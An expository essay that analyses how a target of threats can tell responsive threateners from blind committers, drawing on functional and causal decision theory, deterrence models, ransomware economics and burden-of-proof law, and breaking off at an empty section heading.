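# Telling whether a threat depends on how its target is expected to respond

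## What does it mean for a threat to depend on the target's predicted response?

A threat is a demand backed by harm. The threatener announces that something bad will happen unless the target does what the threatener wants. The target can concede, which means meeting the demand, or refuse and risk the harm. Much of the game theory of threats is about how a threatener can make a threat believable. The target has a different problem, which is to tell apart two kinds of threatener that can look exactly alike. Some threaten only people they expect to give in, so a target known for consistently refusing will get few threats from them. Others would have made the same threat to anybody, so a habit of refusing doesn't prevent their threats and can bring the target serious harm.

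*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives an example called Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and her target. She has written a program that, once started, will publish the information on the internet and cost each of them $1,000,000 unless the target transfers $1,000 within 24 hours. She cannot stop the program herself once it starts. Starting it also sends the target a blackmail letter. The blackmailer would like the $1,000 but does not want to ruin herself, and she can predict the target's behavior perfectly. She therefore starts the program if and only if she predicts that the target would pay on receiving the letter.

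Soares and Fallenstein (2015) described an earlier version in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, with an AI system as the target. A researcher obtains the source code of an AI that trades on the stock market, and builds a virus that would crash the market and cost both of them at least $150 million. The virus stays inactive for a day after release, and a payment of $100 million permanently stops it. The researcher is very risk averse and releases the virus only after becoming quite sure that the AI will pay.

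In a variant of the Mechanical Blackmail, the blackmailer starts the program whatever she predicts, perhaps because she has sworn an oath or never looks at her own forecast. The target still receives the same letter demanding the same sum, still has 24 hours, and is still the only one who can stop the program. The cases differ in what would have happened if the target had been the sort that refuses. The original blackmailer would not have started the program, but the one in the variant would have started it anyway, and both parties would have lost $1,000,000.

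If a target is certain it would refuse and still gets the letter, it can conclude that the blackmailer either predicts less well than the story assumes or is the altered blackmailer, because a perfect predictor who threatens only payers would never have written to it. A target that would pay can't draw this conclusion, since both blackmailers write to payers.

The original blackmailer is a *responsive threatener*, meaning she threatens only because she predicts that the target will concede. The altered one is *unresponsive*, and unresponsive threateners come in several kinds. A *blind committer* has been bound, by itself or its maker, to make and carry out a threat regardless of any prediction about the target, though it stops if the target meets the demand. A *malfunctioning system* threatens or does harm because of a fault, and may not stop even then. An *irrational agent* ignores the threat's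 disadvantages to itself, or values the harm for its own sake.

### Depending on an act and depending on a prediction

Every threat, even a blind one, depends on the target's actual response, because the harm follows only if the target refuses. This is different from depending on the target's predicted response. In *Commitment and Extortion*, Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer (2007) define a conditional commitment as a function from other players' actions to one's own. Their example is a kidnapper who will free the hostage for a ransom and otherwise cut off another toe. They point out that an unconditional threat would be useless, because a kidnapper who means to cut off the toe either way gives no one a reason to pay.

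In one of their small games, Row picks top or bottom, and Column then picks left or right. After top, left gives both players 2 and right gives both 0. After bottom, left gives Row 1 and Column 3, while right gives Row 3 and Column 1. Left is always better for Column, so without commitments Row plays top and each gets 2. But if Column can bind itself in advance to answer top with right and bottom with left, Row would get 0 from top and 1 from bottom, so Row plays bottom and Column gets 3.

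Once Column has committed, its harm here depends on what Row does, not on a forecast of what Row will do. But Column did rely on a forecast when it decided to commit, because committing benefits Column only if Row prefers 1 to 0 and acts on that preference. If Row plays top regardless, Column gets 0 when it could have had 2. So whether Column counts as responsive depends on whether one looks at its decision to commit or at what it does afterward.

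### Three points at which a prediction can enter

A prediction of how the target will respond can affect whether the threatener becomes disposed to make threats, whether it issues this particular threat, and whether it carries the threat out.

In the Mechanical Blackmail, the point that matters is when the blackmailer issues the threat. She decides whether to start the program based on her forecast of how this target will respond.

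Dependence is harder to see when it arises at acquisition, when the threatener adopts its policy. Imagine a blackmailer who noticed last year that most people pay, and wrote a script that sends the letter and starts the clock for every name in a database. When the script issues a threat, it treats known refusers and known payers alike. Yet she would never have written it if people in general refused blackmail. Her prediction was about people in general, so one target's steadfastness would not have kept that target's name off the list. Whether a calculating threatener can exploit this gap by deliberately blinding itself to each target's likely response is a large, separate question.

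If the target refuses, a threatener that has not bound itself can still choose whether to carry out the threat. Harrenstein and colleagues recount the standard argument that such a threat is not credible, because once Row has played top, Column can't change that and does better by playing left than by carrying out the threat. The threatener may still do the harm if it predicts that this will make the target comply, like the kidnapper who expects that cutting off one toe will produce the ransom. The blackmailer's program removes the choice, so after launch the harm depends only on whether the target pays.

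The four types differ in where a prediction makes a difference, and in whether conceding ends the matter.

| Type | When it acquired its disposition | When it issued this threat | When it carries the threat out | Would conceding stop the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive threatener | Usually: it has learned that targets concede | Yes: it leaves a predicted refuser alone | Sometimes: it may back down if the harm would gain nothing, unless it has bound itself | Yes |
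| Blind committer | Possibly: it, or its maker, may have expected targets to concede | No | No: only the target's act matters | Yes |
| Malfunctioning system | No: the fault serves no purpose | No | No: even the target's act may not matter | Perhaps not |
| Irrational agent | Possibly: past threats may have paid | No | No: the cost does not deter it | Yes if it wants the payment, no if it wants the harm |

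The column on issue separates responsive threateners from all the rest, and it is the one that shows whether this target's policy of refusing could have prevented this threat. The last column groups threateners differently, so a target that has correctly ruled out a responsive threatener still cannot conclude that paying will help.

It is also not enough for the *letter* to depend on a prediction, because the harm it mentions may not. In another case from Yudkowsky and Soares, the XOR Blackmail, a homeowner hears a rumour of termites that would do $1,000,000 of damage. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true. She then writes to ask for $1,000 in only two cases: the house is clean and the owner will pay on getting the letter, or the house has termites and the owner will not pay. Whether she sends the letter depends on the owner's predicted response, but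 whether the house has termites does not, so an owner who never pays is as likely to have them as one who always pays.

### The threatener as a function

All this has a compact formal version. Let π be the target's policy, meaning what it would do on receiving the threat, and let π be either *concede* or *refuse*. A threatener is a function T that takes the target's policy and returns an action, *threaten* or *abstain*. A responsive threatener is the function with

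T(concede) = threaten, T(refuse) = abstain.

A blind committer is a constant function:

T(concede) = T(refuse) = threaten.

With two policies and two actions there are four possible functions. Under one of the remaining two, the threatener never threatens anybody. Under the other, they threaten only targets they predict will refuse, which might suit someone who wants to do the harm and needs a pretext, and the best defence is to be known for giving in.

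The action *threaten* is a conditional commitment, in the sense of Harrenstein and colleagues, to harm the target if it refuses and not if it pays. So a blind committer makes the same threat whatever the target's policy, but whether it does harm still depends on whether the target pays. A malfunctioning system that does not stop for payment does the same harm regardless of the target's policy or act.

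Blind committers also appear in the study of program games, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program before acting. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, assume that for every action, players may submit a constant program, which ignores its input and always takes that action. A blind committer is a constant program whose output is the threat.

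They also relax the assumption that a program observes its opponent perfectly, and this affects the definition of responsiveness. In their partial-transparency model, a program receives only a belief, which is a probability distribution over the programs the opponent might have submitted. A map τ gives the belief that each actual opponent produces. In the terms used here, the threatener's behaviour towards a target with policy π becomes T(τ(π)), where T now takes beliefs as its input. If τ is constant, every opponent produces the same belief, so the program receives no information about which opponent it faces.

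A threat can therefore fail to depend on its target in two ways. The threatener may make the threat whatever it predicts, or its prediction may not be based on anything about that target. Suppose a blackmailer would spare refusers but cannot tell them from payers. She writes to everyone because she thinks nine in ten will pay. Her decision depends on her forecast, since she would stop if she expected most targets to refuse, but nothing about any single target changes what she does. A target that knows only that she is calculating may wrongly conclude that its own likely response influenced her, so it also has to ask how well she can tell refusers from payers.

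### A causal test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to investigate the question by experiment. It proposes a test for identifying which parts of a system are agents: a system is an agent if it would have settled on a different policy if its actions had had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would set a different price if it knew that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe exactly is not an agent, because it would not change shape if the pipe were wider.

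Their worked example is a mouse on an icy strip of three squares. It starts in the middle and tries to go left or right, ending up where it meant to go with probability 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right is best. If an experimenter lowers the 0.9 to 0.1 and the mouse has the chance to find out, it switches to going left, and this change in its decision rule is the evidence of agency.

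For a threatener, the relevant effect of a threat is what the target does next. The test is to turn the target from a conceder into a refuser, let the threatener find out, and see whether it still threatens. The threatener must find out because a responsive threatener that hasn't heard the news will also go on threatening, and an observer who doesn't allow for this will mistake it for a blind one. Kenton and colleagues distinguish interventions made before an agent selects its policy, when it can still adapt, from those made afterwards, when it cannot. Suppose the target becomes a refuser on Monday, the blackmailer hears of it on Tuesday, and she decides on Wednesday whether to start the program. Wednesday's decision tests whether issuing the threat depends on the response she expects. If the target instead surprises her with a refusal after the program is running, her conduct is at most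 evidence about how she executes threats, and in the Mechanical Blackmail it is not even that.

The three points in time matter here too. A thermostat does not adapt if somebody rewires the heater to cool the room, so the thermostat alone fails the test. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes. Kenton and colleagues treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) the same way. The finished policy no longer adapts, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment. Likewise, the blackmailer's script is not responsive by itself, but it is when considered together with the woman who wrote it.

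A threatener can be an agent without being responsive. An irrational agent that values the harm for its own sake may still count as an agent by this test, because it may lose interest in a target it cannot harm. But it does not adapt to the prospect of a refusal, and responsiveness is sensitivity to that prospect specifically.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) adds a caution that bears on the function definition. Anything counts as an agent if we may assign it a constant utility, because all its possible actions are then equally good. Such a description makes no false predictions, but it makes no informative ones either. The paper therefore calls a system a "non-trivial agent" only if it behaves differently in at least two settings. This is close to the requirement that T not be constant, and evidence from a single setting is never enough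 to show that either condition is met.

### Why a single threat cannot settle the question

A single threat shows the value of T for only one predicted response. If the target is a conceder and the threatener knows it, the letter shows that T(concede) = threaten. That is true of both the responsive blackmailer and the blind one, who differ only in T(refuse). The letter doesn't show the value of T(refuse), so the target can't tell from it which kind of blackmailer sent it.

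The method of Kenton and colleagues has the same limit. Their algorithm takes the results of interventions as input, and draws an arrow from one part of a system to another only if changing the first, with everything else held fixed, changes the second. They fault an earlier definition of agency, based on how well an objective compresses a system's behaviour, because it depends only on what the system actually does and so may misclassify the rock as an agent. Their guarantee of a correct answer also rests on strong assumptions, including that every agent involved chooses optimally in every situation, which an irrational agent does not do.

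A target being blackmailed can rarely run the experiment, because it cannot be both a payer and a refuser towards the same threatener on the same day. It can sometimes look instead at how this threatener treated other people who were known to refuse or, if the threatener is a program, at what its code does on an input the target never gave it. Kenton and colleagues note that experiments of their kind are most practical where they take few resources, as in software simulations.

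### Why the answer matters to some targets and not to others

Two theories of rational choice treat the missing case very differently. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best causal consequences from now on. A target that follows CDT and finds the program already running pays $1,000 to avoid losing $1,000,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory (FDT), the view that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that anyone runs or predicts it. A target that follows FDT refuses because it reasons that if its procedure led to refusal, the blackmailer would have foreseen this and left the program alone.

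In the altered story the CDT target pays again, for the same reason. The FDT target switches from refusing to paying, because this blackmailer ignores her forecast and would have started the program anyway. If the target refused, it would still get the letter and would lose $1,000,000. (If a blackmailer acts on her forecast but can be wrong, the FDT target's answer depends on her error rate, and philosophers dispute whether refusing makes sense at all once the letter has arrived.) After receiving the letter, a CDT target doesn't need to know which blackmailer it faces, as long as paying would stop the program, but an FDT target does.

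Yudkowsky and Soares use a pair of calculators to explain the relation that the FDT target must detect, which they call *subjunctive dependence*. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will give the same answer to the same sum, and anyone who imagines one of them correctly giving a different answer should imagine the other doing so too. If both are pink, that is a coincidence, and the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the one in Paris were green. A responsive threatener's forecast subjunctively depends on the target's decision, as one calculator's answer does on the other's, whereas a blind committer's threat has no more to do with that decision than a calculator's colour has with the sum.

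Their theory assumes we already have a map of which things depend on the decision in this way. There is a developed account of how to infer a map of causal dependence from observation and experiment, but there was none for subjunctive dependence when they wrote. They call finding one perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

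## What does each kind of mistake cost?

A target makes a *false concession* when it mistakes a responsive threatener for a blind committer and gives in. It makes a *false refusal* when it mistakes a blind committer for a responsive threatener and refuses. A false refusal does immediate damage, because the threatener carries out the threat. In a false concession, the target at first loses only what it gives up, but a target known for making them will receive threats that nobody would otherwise have sent.

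Three quantities describe the stakes. P is what the target loses and the threatener gains if the target concedes. H is the harm to the target if it refuses and the threatener carries out the threat. K is what the threatener loses by carrying it out. H is larger than P throughout, because otherwise the target would have no reason to concede.

### When refusing everyone is cheaper than paying everyone

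Suppose the target cannot tell threateners apart at all and has to treat every threat alike. Blind threats arrive at a rate of b a year whatever its policy is. Responsive threats arrive at a rate of r a year if threateners predict that it concedes, and never if they predict that it refuses. If those predictions are accurate, the yearly costs are

always conceding: (b + r)P

always refusing: bH.

Refusing is cheaper when bH is less than (b + r)P, which is the same as

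b/(b + r) < P/H.

The left side is the share of blind threats among all threats a conceder receives. Refusing saves the target rP a year by deterring some threats, but loses it b(H − P) a year on blind threats whose harm it could have avoided by conceding.

Suppose P = 10, H = 100, K = 2, b = 2 and r = 8. Always conceding costs 10 × 10 = 100 a year, and always refusing costs 2 × 100 = 200. The blind share (0.2) exceeds P/H (0.1), so this target does better to pay everyone, even though four in five of the threats it pays are responsive and would stop if it became known for refusing.

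A target that already refuses can't learn the share of blind threats from its own experience, because it receives only the two blind ones. It might conclude that all threats are blind and that paying would cut its costs from 200 to 20. But if it started paying, the eight responsive threateners would threaten it too, and its costs would fall only to 100.

A target can also move the threshold by preparing for the harm. *To pay or not* (Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright, 2019) models ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. The harm in this model is what the files are worth to the victim, which is close to zero if she has a recent backup. In the example, cutting H from 100 to 50 would raise P/H to 0.2 and make the losses from the two policies equal, and with any smaller H, refusing would lead to the smaller loss.

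In the Mechanical Blackmail, P/H is only $1,000/$1,000,000, or 0.001. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a blackmailer who has a 0.0009 chance of wrongly predicting that the target will pay. For a target that refuses, this mistake has the same effect as a blind threat, because the letter comes anyway and the program runs. A target that pays always gets the letter and loses $1,000, while one that refuses gets it 0.09% of the time and loses an average of 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900. Refusing is better by $100 on average, and their FDT agent refuses.

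They then write that the agent pays if the chance of error is 0.011%, which doesn't follow from their own figures. Refusing should be even more attractive at 0.011% than at 0.09%, because it loses 0.00011 × $1,000,000 = $110 on average, while paying loses $1,000. The agent should start to pay only when the error rate passes 0.1%. They probably meant 0.11%, at which refusing loses $1,100 on average. The slip doesn't damage their argument for FDT, but the case for refusing is fragile here, because refusing is no better than paying if one blackmailer in a thousand would have sent the letter anyway.

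In the stock-market story of Soares and Fallenstein, by contrast, P/H is about 100/150, so refusing is the better policy as long as fewer than two in three such threats would have come anyway. The case for a general policy of refusing is therefore strong against threateners who ask for a large part of what they could destroy, and weak against those who ask for little.

### Adding an imperfect classifier

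Most targets have some evidence about who is threatening them. A classifier is any method of turning this evidence into a label. Suppose the target concedes to threats labelled blind and refuses the rest. The classifier labels a blind threat correctly with probability s, so the rate of false refusals is 1 − s. It mislabels a responsive threat as blind with probability f, so f is the rate of false concessions.

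A responsive threatener now faces a target that sometimes pays and sometimes doesn't. Assume that it knows f, that it cannot tell which label its own threat will get, and that it has bound itself to carry out the threat if the target refuses. It then gains P with probability f and loses K with probability 1 − f. Threatening is worthwhile only if

fP > (1 − f)K, or equivalently f > K/(P + K).

A responsive threatener expects a net gain from threatening only if the rate of false concessions, f, is above K/(P + K), which is 2/12, or about 0.167, in the example. With s = 0.8 and f = 0.1, it expects to gain 1 and lose 1.8, so it doesn't threaten. With f = 0.3, it expects to gain 3 and lose 1.4, so all eight threaten.

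| Outcome | Yearly cost at f = 0.1 | Yearly cost at f = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct concessions to blind committers | 16 | 16 |
| False refusals of blind committers | 40 | 40 |
| False concessions to responsive threateners | 0 | 24 |
| Correct refusals of responsive threateners | 0 | 560 |
| Total | 56 | 640 |

At f = 0.1, the classifier costs less than either refusing everyone or paying everyone. At f = 0.3, it costs more than three times as much as refusing everyone and more than six times as much as paying everyone.

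The target loses only 24 from the false concessions themselves. Most of the damage comes from threats that the classifier labels correctly, because the target refuses 5.6 responsive threats a year and each of those threateners has committed to doing 100 of harm. False concessions therefore do most of their harm indirectly, by encouraging threateners who hope for one and are then refused.

Above the critical rate of 0.167, the total falls as the classifier mislabels more responsive threats. It is about 736 just above that rate and 640 at 0.3, and it would be 136 if the classifier mislabelled every responsive threat. A target does worst when it pays just often enough to attract threats but refuses most of them.

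Below the critical rate, no responsive threats arrive for the classifier to mislabel, so with f = 0.1 it never makes a false concession in practice. The target's records would show no false concessions at either f = 0.1 or f = 0.01, so the target could not use them to tell how close it was to the critical rate.

The critical rate varies a great deal with K. The blackmailer in the Mechanical Blackmail would lose $1,000,000 by carrying out her threat, so she needs to be more than 99.9% sure of getting her $1,000. A ransomware criminal, by contrast, loses almost nothing by leaving a victim's files encrypted. Cartwright and colleagues report estimates that between 2% and 40% of the victims of CryptoLocker, an early strain, paid, and it still brought in a great deal of money. The critical rate also depends on the size of the demand. If the threatener in the example asked for 5 instead of 10, the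 rate would rise to 2/7, or about 0.29, so it would need to be surer that the target would pay. But a smaller demand also lowers P/H, which makes paying everyone look better to the target.

Work on military deterrence uses a very similar formula. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) models an alliance whose members vote on whether to retaliate. An aggressor gains B from an unpunished attack and loses C if the alliance retaliates, so it attacks only if the probability of retaliation is below B/(B + C). Replacing retaliation with refusal, B with P and C with K gives the condition that 1 − f is below P/(P + K), which is the critical rate again.

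### Why slightly more leniency can cost so much

A classifier usually produces a score, and the target treats a threat as blind if its score is above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more blind threats but also misclassifies more responsive ones as blind, so s and f rise together.

Suppose that lowering the bar slightly moves the classifier from s = 0.8 and f = 0.1 to s = 0.9 and f = 0.2. This halves the false refusals and cuts the cost of blind threats from 56 to 38. But f is now above the critical rate, so the eight responsive threateners add 656, bringing the total to 694. A target that looked only at blind threats would think the change was an improvement.

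Standard measures of accuracy do not show this. Aambø compares voting rules by plotting the rate of correct retaliation against the rate of mistaken retaliation, and chooses the voting threshold with the largest gap between the two, known as Youden's J. For a classifier of threats, the corresponding gap is s − f, which is 0.7 both before and after the change, even though the target's losses rise twelvefold. Aambø acknowledges that the method does not capture the alliance's full strategic payoffs. In an illustration with stylised probabilities, an alliance of four that retaliates on two votes does so after about 92% of real attacks and 12% of false alarms, on average. An aggressor would then attack only if it stood to gain at least about 11.5 times what it would lose from retaliation. Whether the gap between 92% and 12% is good enough depends on how many aggressors have stakes near that ratio,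 which Youden's J does not measure.

### The assumptions behind the jump

The sudden rise in cost at the critical rate depends on what the responsive threateners know and how firmly they have committed themselves. The next table changes one assumption at a time, keeping the example's numbers and s = 0.8.

| Assumption about responsive threateners | Yearly cost at f = 0.1 | Yearly cost at f = 0.3 |
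|---|---|---|
| They know f and have bound themselves | 56 | 640 |
| They believe the target always pays | 784 | 640 |
| Half have K = 2 and half have K = 10 | 56 | 348 |
| They carry out only half of refused threats | 424 | 360 |
| They always back down when refused | 64 | 80 |
| They foresee the label on their own threat | 64 | 80 |

If threateners wrongly believe that the target always pays, a low f does not deter them, and a strict classifier harms the target most because it makes the target refuse the most threats. So the target needs a low f and needs threateners to know about it. An accurate classifier might be worse for the target than no classifier if the target keeps it secret.

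Differences among threateners make the jump less abrupt. Those for whom carrying out the threat costs 10 have a critical rate of 0.5 and are still absent at f = 0.3. With many different values of K, or many different beliefs about f, the change would be gradual. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) includes such differences in a model of cyberattacks. Each attacker's gain from attacking is private information and comes from a continuous distribution, so a small fall in the chance of punishment brings in only a few more attackers.

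How firmly a threatener is bound to follow through matters even more. If a responsive threatener backs down whenever the target refuses, a refusal does the target no harm. Such a threatener has nothing to lose, so it will make threats at any f above zero, but the target loses only through its false concessions. Threateners who follow through half the time are much worse for the target. Their expected loss from a refusal is 1 instead of 2, which lowers the critical rate to 1/11 (about 0.09). The classifier with f = 0.1 therefore no longer deters them, and they still do a lot of harm.

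In the last row of the table, the threatener can foresee how the classifier will label its threat. It makes the threat only when it will be paid, so it never has to do the harm. The perfect predictor in Mechanical Blackmail would belong in this row. The large losses come from threateners who know only the odds of each label.

*Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) describes a similar break in a game between a sender who may deceive and a receiver with an imperfect detector. A detector is called aggressive if it catches deception at a higher rate than it clears honest messages, and conservative if the reverse is true. The sender's equilibrium strategy flips to its opposite at the point where the two rates are equal, so a tiny adjustment to the detector there produces a large change in behaviour. The flip depends on different conditions from K/(P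 + K), but it also happens because the opponent knows the detector's error rates and adapts to them.

All these figures are based on the assumption that f depends only on the classifier. If a responsive threatener can use resources to look blind, f also depends on how much it is willing to use.

### When paying does not stop the harm

The cases so far assume that the threatener stops once the target concedes. If a malfunctioning system does the harm anyway, the target loses P + H by conceding and H by refusing. In the example, those losses are 110 and 100, so the target should refuse, even though refusing deters nothing. The fact that a threat is unresponsive therefore doesn't imply that the target should concede. A classifier that only separates responsive threats from unresponsive ones would give malfunctioning systems and blind committers the same label, and the target would concede to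 both.

Often the target will be unsure whether paying works. Paying costs P plus the expected remaining harm, so it beats refusing when the chance that it stops the harm is greater than P/H, the same ratio as before. In the example, the target breaks even at a 10% chance. Paying a system that cannot stop wastes 10, while refusing to pay one that would have stopped costs an extra 90. A target that is seriously unsure whether a system has malfunctioned should therefore usually lean towards paying, provided that doing so does not raise f by teaching responsive threateners to imitate a fault.

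Both kinds of case occur in ransomware. Cartwright and colleagues mention "fake" ransomware that destroys the files, so paying the ransom can't recover them. They also report that one strain, CryptoWall, gained a good reputation for returning files, and that the University of Calgary paid $20,000 and got its files back. For a victim who would pay $5,000 to recover her files and faces a demand for $500, paying is worthwhile on average only if the strain returns files more than one time in ten. If the attackers choose their victims by predicting who will pay, she also has to count the attacks that her paying invites. Cartwright and colleagues' formal model leaves out criminals who take the money and keep the files, though they call this possibility clearly important.

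Paying can still help when the threatener is irrational. The same model, adapted from the economist Reinhard Selten's work on kidnapping, includes what Selten called irrational aggression. When the victim answers a demand D with an offer C, the threatener destroys the files with probability a(1 − C/D), where a is a constant between 0 and 1. The risk is therefore a/2 if the victim offers half the demand and zero if the victim offers all of it. A threatener like this gives the victim an extra reason to pay in full, unlike one that wants the harm for its own sake.

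It can be hard to tell a deliberate attack from a fault. Baliga and colleagues give the example of Stuxnet, a computer worm that made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility fail for more than a year. The Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineering or domestic sabotage, and European researchers eventually found the worm. Stuxnet came with no demand, so it was not a threat in the sense used here, but it shows that even a well-resourced victim can mistake an attack for a breakdown.

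### How strong should the evidence be?

A target with a classifier has to settle how much evidence of blindness it will require before it pays. The obvious method is to take each threat as it comes and compare the costs of the two mistakes. Suppose responsive threateners always back down when refused. A false concession then wastes P, and a false refusal costs H − P more than paying would have. If p is the probability that this particular threat is blind, paying is better when

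p(H − P) > (1 − p)P, or equivalently p > P/H.

So in the example, the target should pay whenever it thinks the threat has more than a 10% chance of being blind. This is a very low standard of proof, but it is the right one given the assumption. Threateners who always back down will write at any f above zero, so the target's leniency affects how much it pays them but not how many of them there are.

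The method goes wrong once threateners bind themselves. Refusing then costs the target 100, no matter who sent the threat, and paying costs 10, so a target that decides on each threat separately will pay every time and lose 100 a year. A target that sticks to the classifier with f = 0.1 loses 56 a year, but to do so it must refuse a fifth of the threats that reach it, even though all of them come from blind committers.

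The same difficulty arises in law. Kaplow, in *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior*, asks how much evidence a court should require before imposing a sanction, given that people will adjust their conduct to that standard. In the simplest version, people choose between a harmful act and a harmless one, and the best standard again maximises Youden's J, here the chance that a harmful act is sanctioned minus the chance that a harmless one is. But mistaken sanctions can also discourage useful conduct, as when a firm gives up promotional pricing for fear of being found anti-competitive. When Kaplow adds this effect, the best standard has almost nothing in common with the one for the simpler problem. It depends on how harmful the bad act is, how valuable the good one is, how often people have the chance to do good, and how many people of each sort are close to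 changing their minds.

It also differs from the rule that courts commonly use, which asks whether guilt is more likely than not, and from any rule that merely replaces 50% with 75% or 95%. Kaplow also criticises models that assign a fixed cost to each kind of error, because those costs depend on behaviour that the standard itself changes. In the example, a false concession costs 10 if threateners always back down, but if they have bound themselves, the few false concessions that take f past the critical rate lead to hundreds in harm. Kaplow's longer treatment, *On the Optimal Burden of Proof*, finds that the best standard also depends on whether the authorities patrol for harmful acts, investigate those they hear of, or audit at random.

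Kaplow's models do not transfer directly, because a target cannot deter blind committers or discourage them from doing anything useful, and it suffers the harm itself if it wrongly refuses one. But his point about people close to changing their minds explains the jump well. In the example, all eight responsive threateners have the same stakes, so they all change their minds at the same value of f.

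The critical rate K/(P + K) sets a ceiling on false concessions that depends only on the threatener's stakes, not on H, b, r or s. The target's own losses from errors determine how close to that ceiling it should go. When H is large it should go close, because each increase in s reduces those losses a lot, but it should leave some margin if it is unsure of K or its own f. If blind threats are common enough, it should ignore the ceiling and pay everyone. With the classifier at s = 0.8 and f = 0.1, and the rest of the example unchanged, that happens when b passes about 4.4 a year.

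When a defender's errors do not suddenly change the number of attackers, the penalties for those errors influence her decisions more steadily. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) models a defender who sets a detection threshold against a strategic attacker hiding in ordinary noise. In equilibrium she chooses the threshold at random, and as the penalty for false alarms rises, she shifts probability towards higher thresholds. A target of threats might likewise choose at random whether to concede.

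Better evidence does not always help the target either. Baliga and colleagues distinguish false alarms, attacks that go undetected, and attacks blamed on the wrong party. In their model, deterrence gets stronger when there are fewer false alarms, or when attacks that would have been blamed on the wrong party go undetected instead. It can get weaker when the defender detects more attacks whose source is hard to identify, or insists on too much certainty before retaliating. One reason is that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects the others less, so they attack more. Responsive threateners could benefit in the same way if blind threats become more common, because a target that judges each letter by its probable source will pay more readily.

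They also find that a defender does better if it can commit to a policy in advance. The best policy may involve less retaliation after especially ambiguous signals, and it directs extra toughness at the adversaries that are easiest to deter, who aren't necessarily the most aggressive. For a target of threats, this suggests refusing firmly where the evidence points to someone who would have been deterred by a refusal, and accepting more false concessions where the evidence is of a kind that responsive threateners seldom produce.

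*Terrorist Signalling and the Value of Intelligence* (Arce and Sandler, 2007) contains the published model whose two mistakes look most like false concession and false refusal. In the model, a government does not know whether the group attacking it is politically motivated or militant. It may concede to a political group that would not have attacked again (P-regret), or refuse a militant group that then attacks on a larger scale (M-regret). The two types of group differ in what they do after a refusal, not in whether they would have threatened a government known to refuse, so P-regret is closest to paying a responsive threatener who would have backed down.

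Arce and Sandler measure the value of intelligence by the regret it avoids, and ask when a government should spend on intelligence and when on hardening its targets. The example allows a rough version of that comparison. With perfect identification, the target would pay only the two blind committers, at a cost of 20 a year. Paying everyone would cost 80 more, so 80 is the most any classifier could be worth to the target. The one with s = 0.8 and f = 0.1 is worth 44. Raising its s to 0.9 without changing f would reduce the yearly cost from 56 to 38. Halving the harm instead, for example through better backups, would reduce it to 36. The two improvements are worth nearly the same, but hardening carries less risk because it does not change f, while a target that tries to recognise more blind threats may push f past the critical rate without noticing.

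## Does the threatener's type still matter once the threat has arrived?

The calculations so far compared policies before any particular threat had arrived. A target that has already received the letter may wonder whether the threatener's reasons for writing it still matter.

For a target that follows CDT and knows that paying would stop the harm, the threatener's type matters only as evidence of whether the threatener would follow through if not paid. If the probability of that is c, the target pays when c is greater than P/H, the payment divided by the harm. c may be low for a responsive threatener that hasn't committed itself to following through. A CDT target that already knows c and will never face another threat doesn't need to infer the type.

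For a target that follows FDT, the threatener's type still determines how to respond. Besides the pair of calculators, Yudkowsky and Soares use an imaginary lesion to explain why. The lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, although smoking itself is harmless. Giving up smoking would not remove the lesion. Similarly, a blind committer's threat would be there whatever the target would do. A responsive threatener models the target's reasoning, so a different decision would have shown up in the model.

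They also imagine offering a CDT agent two binding promises. One commits it to a choice that a predictor rewards, and takes effect before she makes her prediction. The other commits it to give up smoking. The agent would eagerly accept the first and refuse the second. The same test applies to threats. Before any letter arrives, a CDT agent expecting the perfect predictor of the Mechanical Blackmail would pay up to $1,000 to bind itself to refuse. If it expected the blind version, it wouldn't accept the same binding even for free. So the two theories agree about the threatener's types before the letter arrives, and disagree only afterward.

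### Schwarz's objection

Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, argues that FDT gives absurd advice once the threat has arrived. In his example, you have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if it became public, and you can prevent this by paying a blackmailer $1, once. Under FDT you should refuse, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz asks how that is relevant, since you are already being blackmailed and "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

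He adds two clarifications. First, the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, so someone who follows FDT might really receive the letter. Without this, a defender could object, as one commenter did, that the case is impossible because a perfect predictor never writes to a refuser. Second, you are rationally certain that you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing can't serve as a signal to future blackmailers. Under these conditions, refusing has no good effects once the letter has arrived.

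Schwarz admits that this isn't much of an argument. He thinks refusing is insane, Yudkowsky and Soares think paying is irrational, and neither side can prove its case from neutral premises. He argues more fully against the claim that FDT agents do better. Among people who have received the letter, CDT agents lose $1 and FDT agents are ruined. FDT agents do better only if we also count the letters they never receive. Schwarz accepts that counting these is sensible, and describes it as the standard of an engineer who wants an agent to do well over its lifetime. But he doesn't think this standard determines which act is rational, and FDT might fail even by this standard if somebody set out to punish agents for using FDT.

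Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no theory wins everywhere. They claim that FDT is superior only in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on what the agent does in the problem at hand and not on the theory that led it to act that way. Schwarz objects that this standard is tailored to FDT. CDT's defenders will say that blackmail is unfair too, because the outcome also depends on something the target can no longer control.

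### Replies on behalf of FDT

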